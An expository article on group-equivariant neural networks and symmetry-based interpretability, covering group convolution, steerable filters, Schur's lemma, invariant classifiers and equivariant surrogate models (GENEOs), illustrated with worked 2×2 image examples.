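# Group-equivariant neural networks and symmetry-based explanations of what a network has learned

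## Symmetry groups, invariance and equivariance

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as the grid of pixel values in a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat". It consists of layers of neurons, small units that each compute one number from the numbers in the layer below. The weights in these computations are learned from examples rather than set by a programmer. Image classifiers often have millions of weights, and nobody can tell why a photograph got a particular label just by inspecting them.

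A network is *invariant* to a transformation if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. It is *equivariant* if transforming the input changes the output by a fixed rule. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, illustrate both with a cat that moves one pixel to the right. A classifier's probability for "cat" should stay the same, while a segmentation mask, which marks the cat's pixels, should move with the cat.

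The most familiar equivariant networks are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter of weights at every position in the image. When the image shifts, a layer's outputs shift with it, apart from effects at the edges. In *Group Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Cohen and Welling (2016) showed that an ordinary convolutional layer lacks this property for rotations, and they extended the design to provide it, using an operation they named group convolution. "Group" is a technical term here, and the rest of the subject depends on it.

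### Groups, actions and orbits

A *group* is a set of transformations that contains the result of applying any member after any member and, for each member, the transformation that reverses it. The set therefore includes the transformation that does nothing. When three transformations are applied in sequence, combining the first two first gives the same result as combining the last two first. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) uses the example of the four rotations of a square, C4 = {0°, 90°, 180°, 270°}. Two turns of 90° make one of 180°, and a turn of 270° undoes a turn of 90°.

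The turns by 0° and 180° form a smaller group, C2, inside C4. The set {0°, 90°} is not a group, because two 90° turns make a 180° turn, which is not in the set. Blurs do not form a group either. Two blurs in a row make another blur, but no blur restores detail that an earlier one removed. Quarter-turns are convenient for images because they move every pixel exactly onto a pixel position. A 30° turn moves pixels to positions between those of the grid, so software has to interpolate, and statements that are exact for quarter-turns hold only approximately.

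A *group action* is the rule by which each transformation g turns each input x into an input gx. The identity transformation must leave x unchanged, and applying k and then g must give the same result as applying their composition gk. A 2×2 image with top row (a, b) and bottom row (c, d) can be written (a,b; c,d). A clockwise quarter-turn changes it to (c,a; d,b), so, for example, (1,2; 3,4) becomes (3,1; 4,2).

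The *orbit* of an input is the set of all inputs that the group's transformations can produce from it. The example image's orbit contains four images, including itself. The orbit of the image (1,2; 2,1) contains only two, because a half-turn leaves that image unchanged, and the orbit of a blank image contains one.

Since a turn only rearranges pixel values, a matrix can carry it out. The quarter-turn is the 4×4 matrix of zeros and ones that maps the pixel list (a, b, c, d) to (c, a, d, b). Applying it four times returns the original list. A *linear representation* of a group assigns an invertible matrix to every transformation in the group so that multiplying the matrices matches composing the transformations. The term can be confusing because machine-learning researchers also call the numbers in a network's hidden layers (the layers between input and output) a representation, whether or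 not a group is involved.

### One number that fails and two that work

A function f, which may be a whole network or one of its layers, is equivariant if for every transformation g in the group and every input x

f(gx) = ρ(g) f(x).

On the left, the input is transformed before f is applied, while on the right, f is applied first and ρ(g) then transforms the result. The rule ρ, called the *output action*, may depend on g but not on x, since otherwise the equation would not constrain f. Invariance is the special case in which ρ(g) leaves the output unchanged for every g.

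The pixel sum of the example image is 10 both before and after the turn, so the sum is invariant. Now let h be the sum of the left column minus the sum of the right column, a crude measure of how brightness changes from one side to the other. For (1,2; 3,4), h is (1+3) − (2+4) = −2, and after the quarter-turn it is 4. The image (0,1; 0,1) also has h = −2, but its turned copy (0,0; 1,1) has h = 0. The value of h before the turn therefore doesn't determine its value afterward, so no action of C4 on the output makes h equivariant.

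Adding one more number repairs this. Let v be the top row minus the bottom row.

| Clockwise turn | Image | Pixel sum | h | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1,2; 3,4) | 10 | −2 | −4 |
| 90° | (3,1; 4,2) | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| 180° | (4,3; 2,1) | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 270° | (2,4; 1,3) | 10 | −4 | 2 |

Each quarter-turn takes (h, v) to (−v, h). The turn moves the bottom row to the left column and the top row to the right column, so the new h is bottom minus top, or −v. It also moves the left column to the top row and the right column to the bottom row, so the new v is the old h. For example, the image (0,1; 0,1) has the pair (−2, 0), which becomes (0, −2). The rule is multiplication by the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Applying it four times gives back the original pair, so it defines a linear representation of C4 on two numbers.

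*Transformation Laws in Neural Representations* (Sun, 2026) states the general condition that h fails. An output action exists exactly when inputs with the same output still share an output after the transformation. If f(x) = f(y) always implies f(gx) = f(gy), then sending f(x) to f(gx) is a well-defined rule, and these rules compose as the turns do. If the implication fails even once, no rule can work for both inputs, because it would have to send the same output to two different values.

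Whether a function has an output action depends little on how much information it discards. The pixel sum and h both reduce four numbers to one, yet the sum has an output action and h has none. This is because the value of h after the turn depends on v, which h discarded before the turn. Sun describes this as the difference between discarding information and contradicting it.

Whether a neuron is equivariant also depends on the group. A half-turn takes h to −h on every image, so h is equivariant for C2, but it is not equivariant for C4. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, found the same pattern in the Sobel-X filter, a standard edge filter that also compares left with right. Its output flips sign at 180° but does not change by any fixed rule at 90°.

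A claim of equivariance can also be true but explain almost nothing. A function that never maps two different inputs to the same output automatically satisfies Sun's condition, so it has an output action for every group that acts on its inputs, though that output action may be very complicated. For example, a reversible scrambling of images is equivariant to rotation in this sense, because the output action can unscramble an image, rotate it and scramble it again. The claim starts to explain something when the output action ρ has a simple form, such as a reordering of neurons or a small matrix.

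### The unit to explain may be several neurons

Suppose h and v are two neurons in a trained network. A researcher who studies only h can correctly describe it as the brightness of the left side of the image minus that of the right. This description doesn't explain how h changes when the image turns, because the value of h alone doesn't determine its value after the turn. Sun illustrates the difference between what a function measures and how it transforms with a simpler example, a function that keeps only the first value, u, of a pair. Its output is easy to read, but swapping the pair replaces u with the value the function had discarded.

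The pair (h, v) does have a rule, which is visible in the weights. The neuron h gives weight +1 to the left column and −1 to the right, and rotating that pattern clockwise gives the pattern of v. Cohen and Welling observe the same thing in convolutional networks. If an ordinary network learns rotated copies of one filter, the stack of their outputs is equivariant even though no single output map is. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found such families in a trained image classifier. In one family, ten neurons respond to curves in ten orientations, and rotating the image around a point approximately reorders their responses there. This makes the family, rather than the single neuron, the natural thing to explain.

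A single neuron is sometimes enough, as with the pixel sum or the difference between the two diagonals, a + d − b − c, which changes sign at every quarter-turn. A set of neurons can also have an output action even if none of them is a rotated copy of another. If we replace v with w = h + v, the turn sends (h, w) to (h − w, 2h − w). This rule is linear, but the weights of w are not a rotated version of the weights of h. A search for rotated copies would miss this pair, even though it carries the same information as (h, v).

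### Three uses of symmetry in explanation

A designer can build a network that is guaranteed to have a symmetry whatever its weights, which is called *built-in equivariance*. For example, a classifier that receives only the sum of an image's pixels is invariant to quarter-turns, and group convolution extends this kind of guarantee to far richer functions. Because the symmetry is proved, nobody has to test the trained network for it. But it also holds for a network with random weights, so it does not show what training added.

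Most image networks have no such guarantee for rotation, and any rotational symmetry they have comes from their data. *Data augmentation* is training on transformed copies of the examples, so that a photograph of a cat also appears turned on its side, still labelled "cat". This pushes the network towards treating the copies alike but, as Schlesinger and colleagues stress, does not guarantee that it will.

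Symmetry then becomes something to measure after training. *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014) took this approach to existing image representations. Suppose training leaves a neuron with weights 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00 on the four pixels, where exact invariance would need four equal weights. Its output is 9.99 for the example image and 9.97 for the turned copy. The gap of 0.02 is an *equivariance error*, and it is specific to that image and that turn. An image with 100 in the top-right pixel and zeros elsewhere gives a gap of 1. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* begins by noting that the meaning of "invariant" depends strongly on context. A small average error over photographs is much weaker evidence of invariance than a proof that covers every image.

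Researchers also use symmetry to constrain explanation methods. A *saliency map* scores each pixel's importance to a prediction. If a classifier is invariant to quarter-turns, and the map for the example image gives its highest score to the bottom-right pixel, where the 4 is, then the map for the turned image should give its highest score to the bottom-left pixel, where the 4 has moved. Crabbé and van der Schaar test explanation methods against this requirement. Colombini, Bonchi and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Foundation of Interpretable Equivariant Surrogate Models*, apply the constraint to a surrogate model, a simpler model that explains a complex one by approximating its outputs.

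Constraining a surrogate model to be equivariant provides no evidence about whether the network it approximates is equivariant. A saliency map that does not rotate with the image counts against the map only if the classifier is invariant to rotation. If the classifier processes the original and rotated images differently, the difference between their maps may be accurate.

### What an explanation should deliver

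Liao and Vaughan, cited in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), say that a good explanation should at least be reasonably faithful to how the model works, understandable to the user, and useful for the user's purpose. These requirements conflict. For example, the full chain of functions that a network applies to an input is a perfectly faithful account of the prediction, but the thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) points out that it is no use to a human.

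*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a paper on the study of networks' internal workings, distinguishes two senses of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if it also goes through the same steps. For example, one program might add up the four pixels of the 2×2 image, while another turns the image through all four positions, notes the top-left pixel each time (1, 3, 4, 2), and adds those values. Both return 10, and they agree on every other image. The explanation "It adds up the four pixels where they stand" is behaviourally faithful to both programs but explanatorily faithful only to the first. Comparing outputs cannot tell the programs apart, which limits what a surrogate model can establish.

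Whether an explanation is simple depends on the observer. A short equation can be simple for a physicist but opaque to a doctor. Colombini and colleagues define explanation relative to an observer, so that one system explains another if the observer perceives the first as close to the second and less complex.

Usefulness is the hardest of the three requirements to check, partly because a convincing explanation feels useful whether or not it is true. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) warns that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. One direct check is to test whether people given the explanation predict the model's outputs better than people without it. Crabbé and van der Schaar classify such studies as human-centred, and their own symmetry test as one of the methods that need no human participants.

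By these standards, "this classifier is invariant to quarter-turns" is simple and modestly useful, since anyone who believes it can skip straightening the images first. However, it can leave open much of what the classifier computes. If the function is a weighted sum of the pixels in a 2×2 image, invariance to quarter-turns forces all four weights to be equal, leaving only the pixel sum, up to scale. But if the function can take any form, invariance only requires it to have a single value on each orbit, which allows even a function that returns 7 for every image.

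## What an equivariant architecture proves, and what it leaves open

An equivariant architecture is worth building only if its symmetry is provable and the network can still learn rich functions. The group convolution that Cohen and Welling introduced meets both conditions for the group p4, which contains all combinations of shifts and quarter-turns.

### From one filter to four copies

A convolutional layer slides a filter over the image. At each position it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products, producing a grid of numbers called a *feature map*. The filter could be h from the previous section, the left column minus the right, with weights (1,−1; 1,−1). Cohen and Welling show that filtering a turned image gives the same result as filtering the original with the filter turned the opposite way, and then turning the feature map. So when the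 image turns, the feature map of h does not simply turn with it. Getting the new feature map from the original image requires a turned copy of h, which the layer may not have.

To fix this, they give the layer all four rotated copies of every filter. The four copies share one set of weights, so training adjusts them together. This first layer is called a *lifting layer* because it maps an image, which has one number per position, to a function on the group, which has one number for each combination of position and orientation.

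For example, placing the earlier image (1,2; 3,4) in the top-left corner of a 3×3 image and filling the rest with zeros gives the rows (1,2,0), (3,4,0) and (0,0,0). A 2×2 filter fits in four positions. At the top right it covers (2,0; 4,0), where h is 6. After filtering, the layer replaces negative numbers with zero, a standard step called ReLU. This gives the following four feature maps.

| Filter's turn | Weights | Map for the original image | Map for the image turned 90° |
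|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1,−1; 1,−1) | (0,6; 0,4) | (0,4; 0,2) |
| 90° | (1,1; −1,−1) | (0,0; 7,4) | (0,0; 4,6) |
| 180° | (−1,1; −1,1) | (2,0; 1,0) | (7,0; 4,0) |
| 270° | (−1,−1; 1,1) | (4,2; 0,0) | (1,2; 0,0) |

The lifting layer automatically supplies v, the missing partner of h, as its second filter. When the image turns, each map turns and moves down one row in the table, and the map in the last row moves to the first. For example, (0,6; 0,4) turns into (0,0; 4,6), which appears in the 90° row.

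### The layer on the group and the final pooling

The next layer receives four maps, so its filter has a 2×2 patch of weights for each, 16 weights in all. Suppose 14 are zero, and the other two are a 1 at the top right of the 0° map and a 1 at the bottom left of the 90° map. The first picks up brightness that falls off towards the right, and the second brightness that falls off downwards. Together they respond to a bright block in the top-left corner of the image, here with a value of 6 + 7 = 13.

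The layer turns this filter by rotating each patch and moving it to the next orientation, so the 90° copy reads the bottom right of the 90° map and the top left of the 180° map, which gives 4 + 2 = 6. The remaining copies give 3 and 8. For the turned image, the four responses are (8, 13, 6, 3) instead of (13, 6, 3, 8), the same numbers shifted cyclically by one place. The last step, pooling over the group, keeps only the largest response, which is 13 for both images.

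A designer could pool earlier, by keeping only the largest of the four first-layer values at each position. That would leave a single map, (4,6; 7,4), which still turns with the image but records only how strong each edge is, not which way it faces. The second layer could then no longer detect whether one edge faces right and the other down. Cohen and Welling make the general point that once features are invariant, a network cannot determine whether they are in the right spatial configuration, so they carry the orientations through the network and pool at the end.

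Real networks repeat the same construction with many channels. In a p4 network, the image has one orientation channel and every later layer has four, as *Exploiting Learned Symmetries in Group Equivariant Convolutions* (2021) describes. The last layer depends on the task. *Rotation Equivariant CNNs for Digital Pathology* (2018) explains that a network that classifies tissue images pools over orientations to get an invariant label, while one that marks regions needs an output that rotates with the image.

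### The proof by a change of variable

Write L_u f for the image f after the transformation u. Its value at a point x is the value that f had at the point which u moved to x, so [L_u f](x) = f(u⁻¹x), where u⁻¹ undoes u. With ψ for the filter, the lifting layer computes

[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_y f(y) ψ(g⁻¹y),

where y runs over the pixels and g is a combination of a position and an orientation. Later layers use the same formula, except that the sum runs over group elements k instead of pixels. If the input to such a layer undergoes a transformation u, then

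[(L_u f) ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_k f(u⁻¹k) ψ(g⁻¹k)
= Σ_k f(k) ψ(g⁻¹uk)
= Σ_k f(k) ψ((u⁻¹g)⁻¹k)
= [L_u(f ⋆ ψ)](g).

The second line replaces k with uk, which leaves the sum unchanged because, as k runs through the group, uk takes each value in the group exactly once. The third line rewrites g⁻¹u as the inverse of u⁻¹g. The same argument works for the lifting layer, with pixels in place of group elements, because u rearranges the points of the grid.

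Nothing in these four lines depends on the values of f or ψ, so the result holds for every input and every setting of the weights. The other parts of the network need separate checks. ReLU acts on each number separately, so it commutes with any rearrangement. A bias, a constant that the layer adds to a feature map, must be the same for all four orientations. If the network keeps only every second position, it remains equivariant to quarter-turns and to shifts by an even number of pixels, but not to other shifts. A stack of equivariant layers is equivariant because each layer's output transforms in the way required of the next layer's input. On a pixel grid, the proof applies only approximately to turns by angles other than multiples of 90 degrees.

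### Steerable networks

In group convolution, a turn always acts on the output by permuting four orientation channels. *Steerable networks* let the designer choose a different action. *General E(2)-Equivariant Steerable CNNs* (Weiler and Cesa, 2019) treats a layer's output as a field, a list of numbers at every position, together with a linear representation ρ that specifies how a rotation changes each list. When a grey-scale image rotates, the numbers move to new positions but keep their values, so ρ leaves them unchanged. In a field of arrows, such as wind directions, each arrow moves and also turns.

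Once the designer has chosen ρ_in for a layer's input and ρ_out for its output, the filter must satisfy the *kernel constraint*

κ(gx) = ρ_out(g) κ(x) ρ_in(g⁻¹)

for every rotation g and every position x relative to the filter's centre. Here κ(x) is the matrix of weights from all input channels to all output channels at that position.

The pair (h, v) is a small example. The input is a grey-scale image, so ρ_in drops out, and ρ_out takes (h, v) to (−v, h). The weights of h and v at the top-left pixel are (1, 1). The constraint fixes the weights at the top right as (−1, 1), at the bottom right as (−1, −1) and at the bottom left as (1, −1), which match the actual weights of h and v. So two free numbers determine all eight. If the output also has to be a grey-scale map, the constraint becomes κ(gx) = κ(x), which rules out h on its own and leaves a 3×3 filter with three free weights instead of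 nine: one for the centre, one for the four sides and one for the four corners.

The constraint is linear, so its solutions form a linear space. Software can compute a basis for that space in advance, and the network learns only the coefficients. Weiler and Cesa solve the constraint for the group of all rotations and reflections of the plane and for its subgroups. A larger group guarantees equivariance to more transformations but allows fewer filters. For the full set of rotations, a filter from one grey-scale map to another must be constant on rings around its centre.

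The choice of output action also limits which nonlinearities can follow the filter. ReLU preserves equivariance when a turn permutes channels, but not for (h, v). It sends both (−2, −4) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0). After a quarter-turn, those pairs become (4, −2) and (1, −1), which ReLU sends to (4, 0) and (1, 0). An output action would have to send (0, 0) to both (4, 0) and (1, 0), so none exists. Cohen, Geiger and Weiler (2018) list alternatives in *A General Theory of Equivariant CNNs on Homogeneous Spaces*, such as a nonlinearity that rescales the pair according to its length, √(h² + v²), which rotation doesn't change.

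### Why linear equivariant layers are convolutions

Group convolution is essentially the only equivariant linear layer, and the proof is short. A linear layer on a finite group has a weight κ(g, k) from each input k to each output g. If we transform the input by u, the output at g becomes Σ_k κ(g, k) f(u⁻¹k), which equals Σ_k κ(g, uk) f(k). If we transform the output instead, we get Σ_k κ(u⁻¹g, k) f(k). Equivariance requires these to agree for every f, so κ(g, uk) = κ(u⁻¹g, k), or equivalently κ(ug, uk) = κ(g, k). Setting u = g⁻¹ gives κ(g, k) = κ(e, g⁻¹k), where e is the transformation that does nothing, so the weight depends only on g⁻¹k. Writing the weight as ψ(g⁻¹k) recovers the formula for group convolution. For the four orientation channels of C4, this reduces 16 independent weights to four.

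Kondor and Trivedi (2018), in *On the Generalization of Equivariance and Convolution in Neural Networks*, prove that for any compact group, a feed-forward network is equivariant if and only if each layer is a generalised convolution. Compact groups include all finite groups and the rotations of a sphere. Cohen and colleagues extend the result to fields with any linear representation, and say that the mathematics would not surprise a specialist, since George Mackey proved essentially similar results decades earlier. For continuous groups, the claim that equivariant layers are always convolutions needs some care, and *Homogeneous vector bundles and G-equivariant convolutional neural networks* (2021) characterises the layers for which it holds. *Equivariant non-linear maps for neural networks on homogeneous spaces* (2025) goes beyond linear layers and derives, among other cases, forms of self-attention,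 the core operation of transformer networks.

*Theoretical Aspects of Group Equivariant Neural Networks* (2020) sums up Kondor and Trivedi's theorem as showing that group convolution is the only way to learn equivariant representations. But their definition of an equivariant network requires every layer to be equivariant, with the group moving each layer's neurons around in a way specified beforehand. A network can have an invariant output without meeting that definition. For example, suppose a network takes 2×2 images, and one hidden neuron adds up the top row, a second adds up the bottom row, and the output adds the two. The output is the pixel sum, which is invariant to quarter-turns. The images (1,2; 3,4) and (0,3; 3,4) both give the hidden values (3, 7), but after a clockwise quarter-turn they give (4, 6) and (3, 7), so the hidden values of an image don't determine those of its turned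 copy. A researcher who finds that a trained network's labels don't change under rotation therefore can't conclude from the theorem that the network contains convolutions over rotations.

### Schur's lemma and the weights that must be zero

For any linear layer with weight matrix W, equivariance is the condition Wρ_X(g) = ρ_Y(g)W for all g, as *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) writes it, with ρ_X acting on the input and ρ_Y on the output. A result from representation theory, *Schur's lemma*, turns this condition into a pattern of zeros. It concerns *irreducible* representations, those with no smaller subspace (apart from zero) that the group maps to itself. Kondor and Trivedi use it in two parts:

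1. A linear equivariant function between two irreducible representations is zero unless the two are equivalent, meaning that they differ only by a change of coordinates.
2. Over the complex numbers, a linear equivariant function from an irreducible representation to itself multiplies everything by a single number.

The first part holds because the group maps the subspace of inputs that W sends to zero to itself, and does the same to the subspace of outputs that W can reach. By irreducibility, each of these subspaces is either zero or the whole space, so W is either zero or invertible, and an invertible W is a change of coordinates. The second part holds because W always has an eigenvalue λ over the complex numbers. W − λI is then equivariant but not invertible, so it must be zero.

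The four pixels of a 2×2 image split into three such pieces under quarter-turns. The pixel sum stays the same, the diagonal difference a + d − b − c changes sign, and the pair (h, v) becomes (−v, h). An equivariant linear layer from 2×2 images to 2×2 images can rescale each piece independently and can also rotate the pair, an extra freedom that comes from using real weights. That makes 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 free weights, the same four as before, and the other entries of the matrix are either determined by them or zero. When a layer contains several copies of each piece, the allowed weights form one small matrix of scalars per type, as *A tradeoff between universality of equivariant models and learnability of symmetries* (2022) explains.

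This is useful for interpretation because it rules out some connections before anyone inspects the weights. No linear equivariant layer can pass information from the sum of a 2×2 image to the pair (h, v) of the next image. Only a nonlinear step can mix the types. But the zeros depend on the coordinates. In pixel coordinates, the same matrix can have 16 nonzero entries, and someone looking only at those might see no structure.

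### Averaging over the group

There is a way to make any function invariant without designing an architecture. Apply the function to every transformed copy of the input and average the results:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ_g f(gx),

where |G| is the number of transformations in the group. If the input is kx instead of x, the sum runs over f(gkx), and since gk runs through the whole group as g does, the average is the same. Averaging loses no invariant function, because it leaves a function that is already invariant unchanged.

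Averaging over the transformations can destroy a useful function that is not invariant. For the image (1,2; 3,4), the four values of h are −2, 4, 2 and −4, which average to 0, as they do for every other image. Averaging the absolute value of h instead gives 3, which keeps some information about the edges. Averaging requires one evaluation per transformation. Kondor and Trivedi mention a version that needs less computation for networks that are already equivariant, in which a final layer averages the activations of the layer before it.

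We can run an opaque classifier with millions of weights on all four quarter-turns of an image and average the four sets of probabilities. The combined classifier is exactly invariant to quarter-turns, but this symmetry guarantee doesn't make its inner workings any less obscure. The four runs don't exchange information until the averaging, unlike the orientations in a group-convolutional network, where the second layer in the example combined edges that face different ways.

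### What the guarantee is worth to an interpreter

The proof covers every input, including images unlike anything in the training or test data. If the code implements the formula, rotating any image by a quarter-turn leaves the example network's pooled response unchanged.

The second gain is that there is less to explain. In the layer on the group, the 90° copy's response to an image is always the 0° copy's response to that image turned back by 90°. Once a researcher has established that the 0° copy responds to bright blocks in the top-left corner, they can describe the other three copies without further experiments. *Decomposition of Equivariant Maps via Invariant Maps* (2024) proves more generally that a few of an equivariant function's output components determine all the others.

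Cohen and Welling's network for rotated handwritten digits shows roughly how much less there is to explain. Their ordinary network had 20 filters in each layer. The p4 version had 10, to keep the number of weights about the same, and used each filter in four orientations. It therefore had 40 feature maps per layer instead of 20, but only 10 families to explain. Each filter after the first layer is harder to describe, however, because it has a separate patch of weights for each of the four input orientations. In an ordinary network, such as the one Olah and colleagues studied, researchers have to discover the families first, and the members match only approximately.

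### An invariant classifier can label the orbits in any way

None of this identifies the features that a classifier uses to distinguish classes, and invariance can't identify them either. Invariance only requires a classifier to have a single value on each orbit, so an invariant classifier has the form f(x) = F(orbit of x), where F assigns a class to each orbit. Any F produces an invariant f, because x and gx lie in the same orbit.

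The number of choices for F grows quickly with image size. There are 16 black-and-white images with 2×2 pixels, and quarter-turns sort them into six orbits: no white pixel, one, two side by side, two on a diagonal, three, and four. Of the 65,536 ways to sort the 16 images into two classes, only 64 are invariant, but for each of these, the classifier that gives the opposite answer on every image is also invariant. With 3×3 pixels there are 140 orbits and 2¹⁴⁰ invariant classifiers, about 10⁴². A real architecture's size and small filters narrow the choice further, but that restriction doesn't come from the symmetry. A cat classifier that relies on ears and one that relies on the carpet under the cat can both be invariant to rotation.

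Invariance determines which distinctions a classifier can't make. Keydana (2023), in *Upside down, a cat’s still a cat*, points out that a 6 upside down is a 9. A digit classifier that is invariant to half-turns must give the same label to a 6 and the 9 it turns into, whatever else it has learned.

### Equivariance without a restricted output action

Equivariance is a weaker condition than invariance if the output action is unrestricted. By Sun's condition from the previous section, f has an output action exactly when f(x) = f(y) always implies f(gx) = f(gy). Every *injective* function, one that never gives two inputs the same output, therefore has one. Shakerinava, Mondal and Ravanbakhsh (2022) make this point in *Transformation Coding*, under the heading "Equivariance is Cheap, Actions Matter", and give the output action as ρ(g)z = f(g f⁻¹(z)), where f⁻¹ recovers the input from the output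 z. They add that f needs to be injective only on the data.

For instance, let f map a 2×2 image whose pixels are digits from 0 to 9 to the number formed by writing out the digits row by row. The example image (1,2; 3,4) becomes 1234, and its rotated copy (3,1; 4,2) becomes 3142. This f is injective and therefore equivariant to quarter-turns, with an output action that reorders the digits.

The claim becomes testable when the output action must be linear. A linear action on a single number can only multiply it by a constant. But a quarter-turn multiplies 1234 by about 2.5, giving 3142, and multiplies 0001 by 10, giving 0010, so the digit code fails. Researchers who measure equivariance impose restrictions of this kind. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) recounts that Lenc and Vedaldi searched only among affine actions, which combine a linear map with a constant shift. Schlesinger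 and colleagues obtain an exact guarantee for one of their tests by assuming an orthogonal action, which preserves lengths and angles.

Even requiring an orthogonal action doesn't rule out a lookup table if the layer is large enough. Suppose a layer has 16 neurons, one for each black-and-white 2×2 image, and each outputs 1 for its own image and 0 for all others. A quarter-turn then permutes the neurons, which is a linear and orthogonal action. But any other reversible shuffling of the 16 images also permutes the neurons, because the layer is a lookup table. The size of the output action therefore matters as well as its form. By contrast, for the pair (h, v), a single 2×2 matrix gives the effect of a quarter-turn on infinitely many images.

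## Explaining a classifier by a simpler equivariant model

Often a classifier is already in use when someone asks for an explanation, and it's too late to rebuild it with a guaranteed symmetry. One alternative is to fit a surrogate model to it. If the classifier gives every image in an orbit the same label, a surrogate that gives two different labels within that orbit must disagree with it somewhere, which is a reason to look for surrogates with the same symmetry. Colombini and colleagues build a theory on this idea. They define how far a surrogate is from the original and how complex it is for a particular user, and they test the theory on handwritten digits. The underlying mathematics comes from work on equivariant operators by co-author Patrizio Frosini and his collaborators.

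### Operators that never increase distances

A *group equivariant operator* (GEO) is an equivariant function f from one data space to another, together with its output action t. Each data space has a distance that its transformations preserve. For images under quarter-turns, this distance can be the largest difference between two images at any pixel, because turning both images only rearranges their pixels.

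The output action may discard information. In an example from Colombini and colleagues, f maps a solid object to its shadow on the floor. Moving the object by (x, y, z) moves the shadow by (x, y), so t drops the vertical part of the movement.

A *group equivariant non-expansive operator* (GENEO) is a GEO that never increases the distance between two inputs:

d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ d(x₁, x₂).

The pixel sum is a GEO but not a GENEO, because it can change by more than the image does. Adding 1 to every pixel of (1,2; 3,4) changes the image by a distance of 1 but raises the sum by 4, from 10 to 14. Dividing the sum by 4 gives the average pixel value, which is a GENEO. Bocchi, Frosini and colleagues (2025), in *GENEOnet*, describe the non-expansive condition as a form of resistance to perturbations. If noise changes no pixel by more than 0.01, a GENEO's output can't change by more than 0.01 either.

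A classifier that outputs hard labels is rarely non-expansive. Suppose different labels are a distance of 1 apart and pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255. Any image can then be turned into any other in steps of size 1/255. A GENEO can't change its label at any of these steps, so it has to be constant. In the surrogate theory, the classifier and its surrogate need only be GEOs, but the conversions between their data must be non-expansive.

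### Compactness and convexity

Bergomi, Frosini, Giorgi and Quercioli proposed GENEOs in 2019 as components for neural networks. The GENEOs between two fixed data spaces, for a fixed rule t, form a space of their own, in which the distance between two operators is the largest gap between their outputs on any input:

D(F₁, F₂) = sup_x d(F₁(x), F₂(x)).

If both data spaces are compact, this space of operators is compact too. Therefore, for any tolerance ε, there is a finite set of GENEOs such that every GENEO is within ε of at least one of them.

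For example, a finite set of GENEOs can come within 0.2 of every GENEO that takes a 2×2 image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and outputs one number between 0 and 1. There are 11⁴ = 14,641 such images whose pixels are all multiples of 0.1, and every image lies within 0.05 of one of them. If two GENEOs have the same outputs on these 14,641 images after rounding to the nearest tenth, their outputs on each of them differ by at most 0.1. On any other image, they differ by at most 0.05 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.2, because moving to the nearest of the 14,641 images changes each output by at most 0.05. There are only finitely many tables of rounded outputs, so picking one GENEO for each table that occurs gives the finite set.

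Bocchi, Botteghi and colleagues (2020) stress in *On the finite representation of linear group equivariant operators via permutant measures* that compactness fails for equivariant operators that may expand distances. For example, let fₙ output the nth binary digit of an image's average pixel value. Every fₙ is invariant to quarter-turns. For any two of these functions, there is an image on which one outputs 0 and the other 1, so they are a distance of 1 apart. No finite set of functions can therefore come within 0.4 of all of them.

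Compactness guarantees that a finite set exists, but not that it's small. In the 2×2 example, the number of possible tables has more than a thousand digits.

The space of GENEOs is also convex if the output space is, meaning that a weighted average of GENEOs is again a GENEO. If two outputs each move by at most d, their weighted average also moves by at most d. A designer can therefore learn the weights through training without losing the symmetry or the stability. Bocchi and colleagues add that a strictly convex cost function has a unique minimum on the space of all GENEOs. However, a particular network with adjustable filters covers only part of that space, and training it may still get stuck.

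For linear operators on a finite set of points, the 2020 paper by Bocchi and colleagues gives a complete recipe, provided that the group can move any point to any other. Every linear GEO from such data to data of the same kind is then a weighted sum of rearranged copies of the input φ,

F(φ) = Σ_h μ(h) φh⁻¹,

where h runs over the permutations of the points, and the weight μ(h) equals μ(ghg⁻¹) for every g in the group. There is always a choice of weights for which the sum of |μ(h)| is the largest factor by which F stretches an input. If that sum is at most 1, F is a GENEO.

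One of their examples assigns a number to each corner of a cube, with the cube's 24 rotations as the group. Reflecting the cube in each of the three planes halfway between opposite faces gives three rearranged copies of the numbers. Averaging these copies replaces the number at each corner with the average of its three neighbours. This operation is a GENEO for all 24 rotations but needs only three terms, whereas a sum over the group can have 24.

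### What the observer can translate

Colombini and colleagues represent the observer, the person for whom one model explains another, by a set of allowed translations between data spaces and a complexity score for each building block. Here, a translation converts data from one form to another, such as a colour image to a grey one, rather than shifting an image. Each translation must be a GENEO, so it can't enlarge differences in the data.

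Let f_α be the classifier and f_β the surrogate. A *crossed translation pair* consists of a translation l from the classifier's inputs to the surrogate's inputs and a translation m from the surrogate's outputs back to the classifier's outputs. This gives two routes from an input x to an output. One applies the classifier directly, and the other goes through l, f_β and m. If both routes always lead to the same output, mathematicians say that the diagram commutes. The cost of a pair is the average gap between the routes,

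cost(l, m) = (1/|X|) Σ_x d( m(f_β(l(x))), f_α(x) ),

where X is the classifier's finite set of inputs. The *surrogate distance* h(α, β) is the lowest cost (strictly, the infimum) over all the pairs available to the observer. If there are none, it is infinite.

For example, suppose f_α returns the average pixel of a 2×2 image, and f_β takes a single number and returns it unchanged. The data are the four rotations of (1,2; 3,4), a blank image and an image of all 2s. If the observer can convert an image to a number only by picking its brightest pixel, the surrogate route gives 4 instead of 2.5 for each of the four rotations and the right answer for the other two images. The surrogate distance is (4 × 1.5)/6 = 1.

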